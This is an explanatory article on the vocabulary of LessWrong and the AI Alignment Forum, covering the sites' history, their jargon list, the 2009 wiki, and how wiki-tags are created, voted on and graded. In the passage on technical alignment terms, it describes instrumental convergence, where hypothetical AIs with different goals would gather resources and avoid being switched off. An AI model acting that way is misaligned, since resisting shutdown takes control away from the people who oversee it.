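# The shared vocabulary of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum: wiki-tags, automatic glossaries and the dispute over jargon

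## What are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and what is their jargon?

LessWrong is a public discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site, run by the same team, where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act in line with human values. The two sites share user accounts, software, a database and a vocabulary. Members invented some of the terms, took others from academic fields, and gave some everyday words meanings that an outsider would not guess. They record these terms on wiki pages that both sites display, and since late 2024 some posts have also come with a short glossary that a language model drafted. Members dispute whether the vocabulary helps or hinders, and so do outsiders.

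"Jargon" here means words, or senses of words, that members of a group use and outsiders are unlikely to know. LessWrong keeps a list of common terms and phrases that it describes as jargon, so the word is not an insult there.

### LessWrong and the Sequences

LessWrong began as an offshoot of a blog. In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In February 2009, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts from that blog became the seed material for a new community site, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. (The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the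 effective altruism movement, puts the founding in early March.)

Those posts are the Sequences. Yudkowsky wrote them almost daily for several years, and they later became an edited book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. They cover what it means to believe something, what counts as evidence, how minds go wrong and how to use words accurately, with applications to physics, metaethics, consciousness and AI. In its FAQ, LessWrong describes three core texts as background knowledge that the community commonly assumes, even where people disagree with the ideas. They are the Sequences, Scott Alexander's essay collection *The Codex* and Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

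Much of the jargon is shorthand for something in these texts. "Password", for example, means the answer a person guesses instead of understanding the problem, and the jargon list refers readers to an essay on guessing the teacher's password.

AI was part of the project from the start. Around 2001 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list, SL4, where he grew frustrated with people who could not reason in ways that seemed obvious to him. After failed attempts to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, he began working on AI safety directly. He made less progress than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required. Yet when LessWrong opened, he temporarily banned discussion of AI and the Singularity (a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes explosive, usually because of superhuman AI). Members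 got round the ban by alluding to the "topic that must not be named", which now has its own entry in the jargon list.

The site nearly died after many core members stopped posting around 2013, some to write on their own blogs, and activity fell steadily through 2015 and 2016. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over and relaunched the site on new software. According to a short history written on LessWrong in 2019, the relaunch gave the site its first full-time developers; until then it had depended on volunteers. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both sites today.

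Moderators pick about three "curated" posts each week, and the mailing list for these posts gives some idea of the present readership. In January 2025 it had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened the email.

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and write about almost anything, but moderators review each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes up and reject some. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes the section the team built where anyone can read the rejected submissions.

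### Karma

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the running total is the item's karma. The site's advice is to vote something up if "I want to see more of this" and down for the opposite. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written.

The more karma a user has, the more points their vote adds or subtracts, so a post's karma is usually larger than the number of people who voted on it. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which counts for even more. The stated purpose of weighting votes by karma is to give people who have earned the community's trust more influence than new users. A user with more than 50 karma can also delete comments on their own "personal" posts, the default class for off-topic or divisive material. To delete comments on their own posts that moderators have promoted to the front page, a user needs more than 2,000.

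### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum replaced an older and narrower site, the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Agent foundations is one of several approaches to alignment, concerned with the basic theory of what an agent is and how it should reason. The team wrote in LessWrong's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that it seemed important for researchers with other approaches to communicate with one another, and that the existing LessWrong software could be used to build a place for them. The beta opened on 10 July 2018 and the finished site on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

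The LessWrong team maintains the Alignment Forum, and a board of representatives from major alignment organisations and some independent members oversees large decisions. The team's rule of thumb is that a thought belongs on the Forum if its author would raise it with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. During the beta, the team asked 34 early users to rate how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical work of the sort MIRI does averaged 4.4, new machine-learning work of the sort done at OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2, and clever technical ideas with no bearing on alignment averaged 2.2. The sample was small but already mixed, with interests in both theory and engineering.

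The AI Alignment Forum restricts posting much more than LessWrong does. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, only about 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review. By then, several hundred researchers had contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* page repeats the 2021 text, including the membership figure, so that figure may be out of date. People usually become members only once several existing members are keen to see their work, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

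Posts travel between the sites by different routes in each direction:

- Anything that appears on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, automatically.
- A LessWrong post or comment reaches the Alignment Forum only if a Forum member or an administrator promotes it.
- A non-member can also submit a piece to the Forum directly. It goes up on LessWrong at once, where anyone can discuss it, and reviewers decide within three days whether the Forum will take it. A rejected author gets at least a one-sentence explanation.

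The Forum therefore works as a filtered view of LessWrong. Everything on the Forum also appears on the larger site, so a term that a researcher coins for a few dozen specialists reaches general readers the same day. The two sites keep separate karma systems. At the launch, MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) described LessWrong as showing a main score that combines votes from both sites and a second score that counts only Forum members' votes. The Greek letter omega (Ω) marks the second score, and LessWrong readers can use it to spot Alignment Forum posts in a list.

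### One set of definitions for two sites

A wiki is a collection of pages that users can edit, with a record of every change. Its pages can explain an idea at length. A tag is a label on a post that lets readers find everything on one subject. A glossary defines each term in a line or two, so that readers can look up an unfamiliar word and quickly return to the text.

LessWrong has had a wiki since 2009 and merged it with its tags in 2020. Each combined page, called a wiki-tag, has an explanation at the top and a list of posts below. The explanation may be very short. The wiki-tag "Intellectual Progress via LessWrong" has only a notice that the page is a stub, followed by its posts. These are sorted by relevance rather than popularity, so a post with 486 karma comes eighth, below two with 31 and 27.

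The jargon list is a glossary on a wiki page. It runs alphabetically from ADBOC ("agree denotationally, but object connotatively", meaning that a statement is literally true but its implications are objectionable) to YMMV ("your mileage may vary"). YMMV, like AFAICT and tl;dr, is ordinary internet shorthand and hardly jargon in the sense used here.

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum share a single copy of all this material. The AI Alignment Forum displays the same jargon list, including its revision history, under its own name. Both sites also have an *Old Less Wrong About Page* with the same wording, lead editor and date of last edit, 17 September 2020. On the AI Alignment Forum's *Wiki/Tagging* page, edits in the history carry the label "LW".

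A researcher who looks up a term on the Alignment Forum gets the text that LessWrong's users wrote, including any mistakes. The jargon list once expanded TAI as "Threats of Artificial Intelligence". It now says "Transformative Artificial Intelligence", which means roughly AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution. Both sites use the same page, so a correction like this appears on both.

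### Four kinds of jargon

The jargon list is alphabetical, but its entries can be sorted by origin into four groups, with some overlap.

**Coined terms** are names that members made up or adopted for something they wanted to talk about. An *ugh field* is a subject that a person thinks about less and less through conditioning. For example, someone with an unpaid tax bill feels a little discomfort whenever they think of it, learns without noticing to avoid the thought, and after some months no longer thinks about tax at all. *Tsuyoku naritai* is Japanese for "I want to become stronger", which the community adopted as a name for the wish to keep improving. A Japanese speaker would understand the words but might not know why an essay on reasoning used them.

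**Terms borrowed from scholarship** have an established meaning in an academic field and are jargon only to people outside it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern that would let the program be much shorter than the record itself. *Alief* is the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word for an automatic, gut-level attitude that can contradict what a person believes. A visitor standing on a glass floor above a canyon may believe that the glass will hold and still alieve that it won't. The *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year, comes from health economics and counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health.

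**Ordinary words with a special sense** are easier to miss, because a newcomer may not realise they need looking up. To *update* is to change one's beliefs when new evidence arrives. The word comes from Bayesian probability, where the size of the change can be calculated. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees dark clouds of a kind four times as common before rain as before a dry spell. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, so the chance should now be 50 percent. On LessWrong people mostly use the word without doing the calculation. To *taboo* a word is to ban it and its synonyms for the length of a conversation. Two people arguing over whether a chatbot "understands" English might taboo "understand", say instead which tasks they expect it to do and which they expect it to fail, and may find that they agree. Tabooing a word in this sense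 doesn't imply that it is shameful or socially unacceptable, as the everyday meaning might suggest.

**Technical alignment terms** name ideas about advanced AI. An older thought experiment from the jargon list, the *paperclip maximizer*, helps explain two of them. It is a hypothetical AI built to make as many paperclips as possible. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so such an AI could exist, and great intelligence would not by itself lead it to drop a silly aim for a wise one. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue many of the same means. A paperclip maximizer and an AI built to prove theorems would both have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since each could then do more of its task.

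The jargon list has no entry for these two terms or for alief, but it does cover some older AI vocabulary. *FOOM* is a comic-book sound effect that stands for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. *CEV*, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together, where those wishes agreed.

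A word can also have two meanings. In the jargon list, *Omega* is a hypothetical superintelligent being in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. Next to a post's title, omega marks Alignment Forum karma.

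## Why did the community start writing down its terms?

In April 2009, within about two months of LessWrong opening, a member named Paul Crowley warned that the site was "very likely impenetrable to the newcomer". To illustrate the jargon, Crowley's *Rationalist wiki, redux* (2009) asked readers who one-box, and who defect on the True Prisoner's Dilemma, whether they do so out of a cached thought or *tsuyoku naritai*, the wish to become stronger.

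An outsider would have needed a lot of help to understand that. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. To one-box is to take only the closed box. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Yudkowsky's "true" version, the reader plays against an opponent whose aims the reader does not share at all. A cached thought is an answer that someone repeats from memory without working it out.

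Crowley's remedy was a wiki on Wikia, a free hosting service, where members could collect definitions and links. It replaced a small site, barely a day old, that badger (2009) had announced on 6 April in *Rationalist Wiki* as a place for beginners to find short descriptions, standard references and the jargon. That site ran on TiddlyWiki, which stores a whole wiki in a single file and kept no history of changes to each entry. Crowley instead chose MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia.

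Crowley, the wiki's founder, wrote a second post, *What isn't the wiki for?* (2009), when the wiki was less than 15 hours old and had just over 20 articles by five authors. Crowley wanted to send friends to LessWrong but felt unable to, because the discussions there assumed years of reading Overcoming Bias. The wiki's main goal was therefore "simply to provide a glossary". Debates and new ideas belonged in posts, and anything suitable for Wikipedia belonged there. The page on Newcomb's problem could leave the details to Wikipedia and keep what was unsuitable for it, such as the name "Omega" for the predictor and links to LessWrong posts.

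Other members wanted more than a glossary. Anna Salamon asked for a list of open problems, so that posts could add up to a common project "instead of being like a succession of randomly entertaining newspaper articles". Crowley doubted that good articles come from lists of things to write, but let the experiment go ahead. A commenter called Annoyance had hoped for something like talk.origins, a website that sets out creationist claims alongside the evidence for and against them.

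One reader of the founding post questioned the need for a wiki, suggesting that a single page of links might be enough. In reply, badger said there was too much material for one page, and that the two sites were hard to navigate even for someone who had followed Overcoming Bias from the beginning.

### Short summaries or full articles?

Yudkowsky took up the idea on 22 April 2009. His *Proposal* (2009) divided the work between the wiki and the blog. A wiki page would define a concept in at most about a screenful of text, then link to the relevant posts with a sentence or two on each. Original arguments would go in posts, where readers could vote and comment. When a post mentioned an established concept, its author would normally link to the wiki page instead of an earlier post.

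The model was TV Tropes, a wiki about recurring devices in fiction. Each device's page briefly explains it and lists works that use it, and each work's page lists its other devices, so readers go back and forth for hours. Yudkowsky wanted readers to move between concepts and posts in the same way. An anonymous commenter pointed out a practical benefit as well. A post can link only to posts that already exist, but if it links to a concept's wiki page, people can add later posts to that page, making the old post more useful without editing it.

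Much of the discussion was about whether the wiki should contain only summaries. Vladimir Nesov wanted it to "grow into a thing in itself", with a few sentences at the top of each page, then a longer introduction, then a full article that incorporated the content of the posts. Another commenter, thomblake, gave the best reason for this. Editors can improve a wiki page little by little, but a post should stay as it is once people have commented on it, because the comments respond to that text. Steve Rayhawk added that anyone who wanted to explain a concept slightly better would have to write a new post repeating the old ones, so they probably wouldn't bother.

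Yudkowsky kept to the original division, in which the posts held the "actual meat" and the wiki sent readers to them. When a volunteer offered to generate a wiki page for every post, Yudkowsky refused because readers would spend more time on the wiki and less on the blog. This protected the discussion, but it left the problem that thomblake and Rayhawk had raised. If the best explanation of a term was in an old post, only the post's author could revise it.

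A commenter called newerspeak thought the plan for the wiki was too inward-looking, a tool to help members read each other's posts. Newerspeak wanted part of the wiki to teach reasoning and debate to anyone, and would consider it successful when people on other forums cited it to settle arguments, as they did with the fact-checking site Snopes. "Giving away useful stuff is the best recruiting we can do", newerspeak wrote. Nesov agreed that both the wiki and the blog should be outward-looking.

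LessWrong's rules for creating pages favoured members' needs. A concept qualified once a promoted post had discussed it and a later post had referred to it. That test is sensible for a companion to a blog, but it selects ideas members already talk about, whether or not they would be useful to a stranger.

The wiki soon moved from Wikia to LessWrong's own site. In comments on the announcement, *wiki.lesswrong.com is live*, readers were already describing a shortage of contributors. One reader called the wiki "almost all stubs". Another noted that commenting on the blog was more fun because it was social and earned karma, while wiki edits earned none.

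### The Jargon page

The nearest thing to the glossary Crowley had wanted was the jargon list. LessWrong's *Jargon* page, as it stands on the old wiki, has about 80 entries. Most are one or two lines long, and some refer the reader to a post or to another entry. A few give the flavour:

- *Inferential distance* is the number of steps between what a person already knows and an understanding of the point someone is making.
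- A *steel man* is the strongest possible form of an opponent's argument, even if the opponent never made it.
- *Blues* and *Greens* were Roman chariot-racing teams that became political factions, and members use the names in place of real parties.
- A *hedon* is a philosopher's unit of pleasure, with the warning that "no actual quantifying is done".

The list took a while to become useful. On 23 April 2009 an editor, MrHen, asked whether it should have short descriptions or only repeat the names in the wiki's "Jargon" category. Two years later David Gerard complained that the list still explained nothing and that the abbreviations were on a separate page. According to the old discussion page, which LessWrong has preserved, Gerard proposed a rewrite for beginners on 17 April 2011 and finished it four days later.

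Crowley's sample of jargon is a fair test of the list, and only *tsuyoku naritai* gets a definition that would help a newcomer on the spot. The list defines both "one-box" and "two-box", in identical words, as one of the choices for Newcomb's problem. It expands "PD" only to "Prisoner's dilemma", and it omits "cached thought", although that term had its own wiki page. Some other entries use terms that also need explaining. For example, the list defines "shut up and multiply" as how to do a utility calculation without "scope insensitivity", but doesn't explain that scope insensitivity means caring hardly more about a large harm than a small one.

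Editors also disagreed about what counted as jargon. In April 2009 badger suggested covering anything that a person with "some background in math, psychology, economics, or philosophy" would not recognise. Some time later another editor added terms from moral philosophy, found that someone had removed one or two of them, and objected on the discussion page. This editor, a reasonably well-read layperson, kept having to look up words such as "utilitarianism", "consequentialism" and "deontology" to follow the comments. The editor argued that other newcomers wouldn't understand them either, and that "we are excluded unnecessarily from the conversation".

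Which terms belong on the list depends on which reader it should assume. Consequentialism, the view that the consequences of actions determine their moral worth, isn't jargon to someone with badger's "some background" in philosophy, but to a newcomer without it, the word is as hard to understand as any term LessWrong invented. The old list has consequentialism and deontology but not utilitarianism, which looks more like the result of separate edits than of a policy. A different difficulty is that the entry for "Bayesian" gives three meanings.

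Some words were hard to define publicly. One was "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet. In August 2012 an editor asked how to define it without putting the page "in the wrong Google index".

### Early requests for automatic links

A glossary on its own page helps only readers who know it exists and stop to consult it. In the first discussion of Crowley's wiki, a commenter asked whether software could automatically link technical terms in posts and comments to their wiki pages. The commenter wrote that most wikis left this to authors because words are ambiguous, but that ambiguity should matter less on a specialist wiki. Someone replied that automatic links would be bad and that it would be better to let authors link a term by typing double square brackets around it.

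The Jargon page gives some support to the sceptic's objection. It lists "password", "update", "affect" and "I don't know", which posts also use with their ordinary meanings. A program that matched words alone would link "password" in a post about logging in to an essay about guessing what the teacher wants to hear.

The idea came back on 30 June 2013 in a formal feature request. *Automatically link to (wiki) articles that explain jargon terms* (Grumpy Hippo, 2013) proposed linking the first use of a term in each post, or showing a definition when the reader hovered over it. Logged-in users could turn the links off. The request form asked for a story about a user with a humorous name. In this one, Grouchy Gary follows a link to LessWrong, struggles with the vocabulary and decides that the site is "an echo chamber with its own bizarre set of ideas". After the change, he reads happily from page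 to page. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that links would win anyone over, but it shows what the requester feared. The request is still marked "New" in the archived tracker, and LessWrong added automatic definitions only in late 2024.

### The scholarly wiki that never appeared

In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), proposed a much more ambitious reference work. *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* described a site modeled on Scholarpedia, an online encyclopedia written by experts. Only selected authors would write for the wiki, and experts would oversee the articles without formal peer review. The articles would be about as difficult as those in *Scientific American*. The proposal listed more than 100 sample topics, from the orthogonality thesis to the "AGI Sputnik moment".

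The case for a wiki was that most research on AI risk had never been written up and existed only in people's heads and private documents. A reader who wanted a clear picture had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, then spend dozens of hours talking to experts. A wiki could also present the argument about AI risk better than a paper, because readers who already accepted one step, such as the orthogonality thesis, could skip to the step they doubted.

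Muehlhauser estimated that the plan would cost $462,000 over two years, including $384,000 for part-time remote researchers and writers. It relied on paid work because he had "no hope of doing this entirely with volunteers".

Several commenters doubted that money would be enough. One ran a private wiki at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, and reported that it "hasn't been a great success". Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong member, suggested writing down the unpublished ideas as posts or papers, improving the existing LessWrong wiki bit by bit, and trying to make AI risk an academic discipline. Dai also worried that contributors would use up their energy on the basics and stop before they reached the new material, as had happened with some of Muehlhauser's own series of posts.

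The institute took up the suggestion about the existing wiki. By November 2012, according to *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012), 11 named contributors had created or greatly expanded a set of pages there. The institute described this work as preparation for the scholarly wiki and hoped the community would polish the pages. A commenter requested 12 more articles, and members wrote at least eight, but seven of those were by Alex Mennen. The scholarly wiki never appeared. Years later, a reader of the original proposal asked why and said the LessWrong wiki seemed dead too.

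### The import of September 2020

After the 2017 relaunch, the old wiki stayed on its separate software, with little editing but still about 2,000 page views a day. In September 2020 the LessWrong team began moving it into the new tag system, where its pages would appear in the site's search results and readers could comment on them. Ruby, a member of the team, went through roughly 600 pages and decided what to do with each.

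The team brought over 573 pages and 266,000 words. That is an average of about 460 words a page, much closer to Yudkowsky's screenful than to Nesov's full articles. Ruby, in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, lists what happened to them:

| Treatment | Pages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Became a new tag | 76 | Cached Thought, Planning Fallacy, Superintelligence |
| Merged with an existing tag | 111 | Inferential Distance, Instrumental Convergence, Orthogonality Thesis |
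| Became a wiki-only page | 386 | Jargon, Belief Update, AGI Sputnik Moment |

A wiki-only page looks like a tag page, but users cannot tag posts with it. Two thirds of the old wiki became wiki-only pages, and Ruby gave three possible reasons: the concept was not notable enough, it overlapped heavily with another, or the page was not about a concept in the usual sense. The list does not show which reason applied to which page, though some are easy to guess. "Chat Logs/2009-04-11" is not about a concept in the usual sense, and "Aumann Agreement" duplicates "Aumann's Agreement Theorem".

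Overlapping tags are more of a nuisance than overlapping encyclopedia pages, which can link to each other. Anyone labelling a post would have to choose between three to five near-identical tags, and posts on one subject would be scattered among them or carry them all. Ruby preferred one tag for each cluster of ideas, with links from its page to narrower ones. When in doubt, the team kept odd pages, and moderators could turn a wiki-only page into a tag with a checkbox.

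Merging took more work. Software copied each old page's revision history into that of the matching tag, but people had to combine the two texts by hand. Until they did, readers saw only the tag's text, which was sometimes much shorter. One commenter suggested moving the longer discussions to wiki-only pages, so that people who just wanted a label could skip them. The team preferred to keep everything about a topic on one page and hide all but the start of a long text behind a "Read More" button, which was close to the layered page Nesov had asked for in 2009. The opening paragraph also became the hover preview for links to the page. This gave readers part of what Grumpy Hippo had requested, but only where an author had added a link.

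## How does a term get a wiki-tag, and who controls the page?

The LessWrong team built its first tag in a hurry because, by mid-March 2020, half of all new posts were about Covid-19. The tag let readers hide those posts or see more of them. A list of tagging announcements on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the launch to 21 March. Tags for other subjects followed on 22 April, but only administrators could create them until 9 July, when the team let every registered user do so. The old wiki's pages were added to the tagging system in September, when it was less than six months old.

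### One page for the explanation and the posts

Before the launch, a member of the team suggested that wiki pages and tags share a button, because two kinds of reader would want help while looking at the same post. Some come across an unfamiliar topic and want to learn the basic ideas, which a wiki page would explain. Others already follow the topic and want to see every post about it, which a tag would list.

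LessWrong illustrates the design with the example of functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice. The page that explains the theory can also be the tag for posts about it, so the posts are listed under the explanation instead of under a separate tag.

A checkbox on each page controls whether users can apply it to posts as a tag. With the tag function off, the page becomes wiki-only, like the jargon list. LessWrong tells editors not to worry much about the setting because it is easy to reverse. A page can also be a tag with no explanation, although LessWrong would like every tag to have at least a sentence or two on how to use it.

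The EA Forum copied the design, which its *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* calls "a clever innovation introduced by LessWrong". The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange already had "tag wikis", so the idea was not entirely new.

Some users still find the combination of tags and wiki pages confusing. In July 2025 the user skunnavakkam (2025) asked in *skunnavakkam's Shortform* how useful a wiki for alignment would be, as there didn't seem to be one. When someone pointed out that LessWrong had one, skunnavakkam replied that it did not work like Wikipedia, and later explained that a reader who clicks on a term seems expected to read through a list of posts. Another user, Said Achmiz, found it "bizarre and counterintuitive" to treat tags and wiki pages as the same thing. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, answered that some wiki pages are tags and others are not, which Achmiz found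 even more confusing.

Habryka's main argument, similar to Yudkowsky's in 2009, was that the best explanation of a concept on LessWrong is usually the post that introduced it, written in its author's own voice. He argued that a wiki that repeated the posts would waste effort and give too much authority to whoever edited it. Early in development, the team considered working the best essays into the text of each page, but user testing showed that this took too much work. Tagging a post is much easier than writing an article, so it also makes it easier to get enough contributors, which is the hardest part of starting a wiki.

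Garrett Baker, another user in the discussion, would have preferred a few good articles to many poor ones. Baker finds that searching the posts works better than looking at tags for finding a good explanation to link to. This supports Habryka's view that the good explanations are in the posts, but it also suggests that the tag pages often fail to lead readers to those posts, which is the purpose Habryka gives them.

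### Creating a tag

LessWrong's rule of thumb is that a new tag should have three good posts, preferably by at least two authors. As with pages on the 2009 wiki, a term qualifies through discussion on LessWrong, so an idea that matters a great deal to alignment researchers elsewhere can fail to qualify if members have not written about it.

A tag can also be too broad to be useful. A tag for "reductionistic models" would cover hundreds of LessWrong posts, because so many of them explain things in terms of their parts. *[Site Meta] Quick Guide to Tagging*, from early 2020, gives economics as an example of a good tag and posts beginning with the letter D as a bad one. LessWrong discourages tags of only temporary interest and may reject tags on heated political subjects, even when the site has posts about them.

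Members have not treated the two-author guideline as binding. On 28 July 2020 Ruby opened *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* for arguing about individual tags. One user reported there that they had created "Epistemic Spot Check" even though one person had written every post under it. They did so as an experiment, because other people might write similar posts.

Abram Demski's *PSA* (2020) urged members to help with tagging, and its comments include a good case for narrow tags. One commenter had been making tags for obscure topics, such as "Hansonian Pre-Rationality", whose few posts most readers had forgotten. Only someone with a specialist's interest would know which posts belonged together. A team member agreed that specialists would have to make such tags, but worried that different people would give the same topic different names.

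Staff review every new tag. They may edit it, or delete it if it duplicates another or isn't good enough. They present this review as a reason for users to be bold, and say users can create tags "with approximate impunity".

### How relevance votes work

Anyone can apply a tag to any post, including someone else's. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant, and other users can then vote for or against it. The sum of these votes is the tag relevance score, which is separate from the post's karma. Each vote has the same strength as that user's votes on posts and comments, so it depends on the user's karma.

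A post carries a tag only while the tag's score is above zero. Suppose a user whose vote is worth 2 points adds the tag "Forecasting" to a post, giving the tag a score of 2. Two newer users, whose votes are worth 1 point each, think the post has little to do with forecasting and vote against the tag. The score falls to 0 and the tag disappears. If a fourth user then votes for it with 1 point, the score rises to 1 and the tag comes back. If the first user had instead cast a strong vote worth 5 points, the two objectors would have reduced the score only to 3, and the tag would have stayed.

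One person can add a tag in a few seconds, but removing it may take several people if others have already voted for it. A volunteer called Gyrodiot once tried to remove the "Fiction" tag from the first chapter of a story and reported not having enough voting power.

The score also sets the default order of posts on the tag's page. The *Quick Guide* says a vote should reflect both how far the tag applies to the post and how good an example the post is. The best explanation of "bucket errors" (mistakes from mentally lumping separate questions together) should score very high under that tag, and a post that uses the idea among many others should score lower. Combining the two judgements gives readers a useful reading order but makes the score hard to interpret, because a mediocre post entirely about bucket errors could score the same as an excellent post partly about them.

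Karma is also a crude measure of how well someone knows what belongs under a tag. A user who earned it by writing about productivity has just as strong a vote on the decision theory tag. One check is that tagging activity is public, as the team announced in July 2020. A tag's history on the AI Alignment Forum names the user who applied it to each post.

### Quality grades

In July 2020 the team began grading the tags to help readers find the best ones and volunteers find those that needed work. Every tag starts as a stub, and only moderators can change its grade. The table shows LessWrong's current grading criteria, with examples from 2020. A staff member gave "Effective Altruism" its A grade in the discussion thread after a user had rewritten much of the page.

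| Grade | Main criteria | Example from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A-Class | Lively explanation, many top posts in a good order, advice on what to read | Effective Altruism |
| B-Class | Clear name, great explanation and great posts, but less guidance | Postmortems & Retrospectives |
| C-Class | Adequate basic description and 5 to 10 decent posts | Conservation of Expected Evidence |
| Stub | Default grade, often with a poor description or few posts | Alief |
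| Flagged | Serious problem, such as duplicating another tag | 2020 Election |

An earlier LessWrong version of the scheme had a sixth grade, "Featured", for a handful of exemplary tags.

Moderators may remove a tag's grade and return it to stub status if users apply it to too many posts with no clear connection to one idea. This is the only criterion that directly concerns whether the posts still match the concept.

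The grades confused some volunteers. One, who had improved several descriptions, asked whether the scheme was really a "neglected-o-meter", measuring how far each page fell short of what its subject deserved. A staff member agreed that this was a good way to describe it. "Heuristics and Biases" is central to LessWrong, so its page would need more work to earn an A than a page on an obscure topic would.

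A high grade doesn't mean that an expert has checked the definition. The same volunteer thought "Heuristics and Biases" was probably A-grade but wasn't completely sure of its three definitions and asked for someone to check them. The staff member mostly suggested making the page more engaging and pointing readers to the best posts, but also questioned the definition of "fallacy", saying that LessWrong members don't use the word strictly for errors of logic. The volunteer disagreed. They were arguing about how members used the word, and neither cited a textbook.

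### Names and opening sentences

A tag's name should be what most people would search for. LessWrong prefers "Emotions" to "Affect", although "affect" may be the more technical term. If a familiar word is ambiguous, the name should include a qualifier in brackets, as in "Relationships (Interpersonal)". Other likely search terms can go in the description, which is also searchable.

The description should open with a sentence that contains the tag's name in bold and defines which posts belong under it. Many readers see only the opening paragraph, which appears in the hover preview. Editors can then add examples, links to related tags and advice on what to read first. The team encourages a livelier tone than Wikipedia's and says writers don't need to make every sentence as defensible.

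These rules discourage jargon, which some volunteers welcomed. One disliked the tag "Akrasia", a Greek word philosophers use for acting against one's better judgement, because most of the posts under it were about ordinary procrastination. The volunteer was happy for LessWrong to have jargon but saw "no reason to pay the cost" without a benefit.

A plain name can also mislead readers. A user suggested merging the tag "Coalitional Instincts" with "Blues and Greens", the chariot-team metaphor for political factions, under the name "Tribalism". The creator of "Coalitional Instincts" objected that "tribalism" usually means attacking the other side, whereas the tag also covered quieter behaviour, such as taking pride in one's own side's strange beliefs. The creator argued that people would think they understood "Tribalism" and vote against posts that belonged under the tag, but might read the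 description first if the name were less familiar.

A staff member replied that users who voted against a tag had probably read its description, and that the bigger problem was that most people would never look at a tag whose name they didn't recognise. The staff member's "gut feeling" was that the unfamiliar name cut the number of people who looked by a factor of two to five. The tag's creator came to support renaming the tag. Someone else wanted to keep "Blues and Greens" as a separate tag for posts that used that metaphor, because it had become part of the community's jargon.

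### Why tags drift

LessWrong warns that many people will apply a tag without reading its description or looking carefully at the posts already under it, so the tag can drift from its intended use. It recommends that tag creators choose a very explicit name and, if possible, avoid relying on the description.

The meaning of the "Biology" tag drifted despite its very familiar name. A staff member complained that people applied it to any post involving a biological system, even if the post would not interest a biologist. A familiar name brings in more readers, but it also makes it easy for people to use the tag in whatever sense they already have in mind.

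Tags with similar meanings are even harder to keep apart. One user had made a tag for truth and meaning, then found an empty one called "map/territory", LessWrong's phrase for the difference between beliefs and the reality they describe. The user thought the two tags overlapped heavily but were distinct. A staff member suggested giving them names that made the difference clear, linking their descriptions to each other, and having someone keep watch over both. Because this was a lot of work, the staff member preferred fewer, broader tags by default.

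The best-documented case of untangling two tags concerns "logical uncertainty" and "logical induction". A person is logically uncertain about something when it follows from what they already know but they haven't worked it out. Someone who has never calculated the billionth digit of pi, for example, might reasonably give each possible digit a probability of 10 percent, even though the answer is fixed. Logical induction is one method, devised by MIRI researchers, for assigning and improving such probabilities. Everything about logical induction is therefore also about logical uncertainty, but the reverse isn't true.

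LessWrong had a tag for logical induction but none for the wider subject of logical uncertainty, and posts on the wider subject had collected under the existing tag. In the discussion thread, a user suggested either adding a "logical uncertainty" tag or renaming the existing one. Someone replied that a new tag was probably better but would take an unusual amount of work, because a search for the phrase would miss some important posts.

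The user created the new tag and applied it to every post under the old one, "logical induction". Some posts that were only about logical uncertainty remained under the old tag, and the user couldn't remove them. A staff member misread the problem and offered to delete "logical induction" and redirect its address to the new page. The user explained that both tags should exist, and had already voted for the posts that belonged under "logical induction" and against those that most clearly didn't. The staff member offered to look at those votes and match them, perhaps with a colleague's help.

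The user knew from the start what both terms meant and could have defined them in a sentence or two. Changing the list of posts was the real work, because rewriting a tag's description does not remove any posts from it. The definition at the top of a tag page may therefore not match the posts listed below it.

A wiki-tag is therefore better evidence of how members have grouped posts than of what a term means. Its description defines the term, but may reflect only one editor's view of how members should use it. People can apply the tag without having read the description, so the list of tagged posts may not match it. That list shows how members have used the label, and comes from many small decisions, some of them careless.

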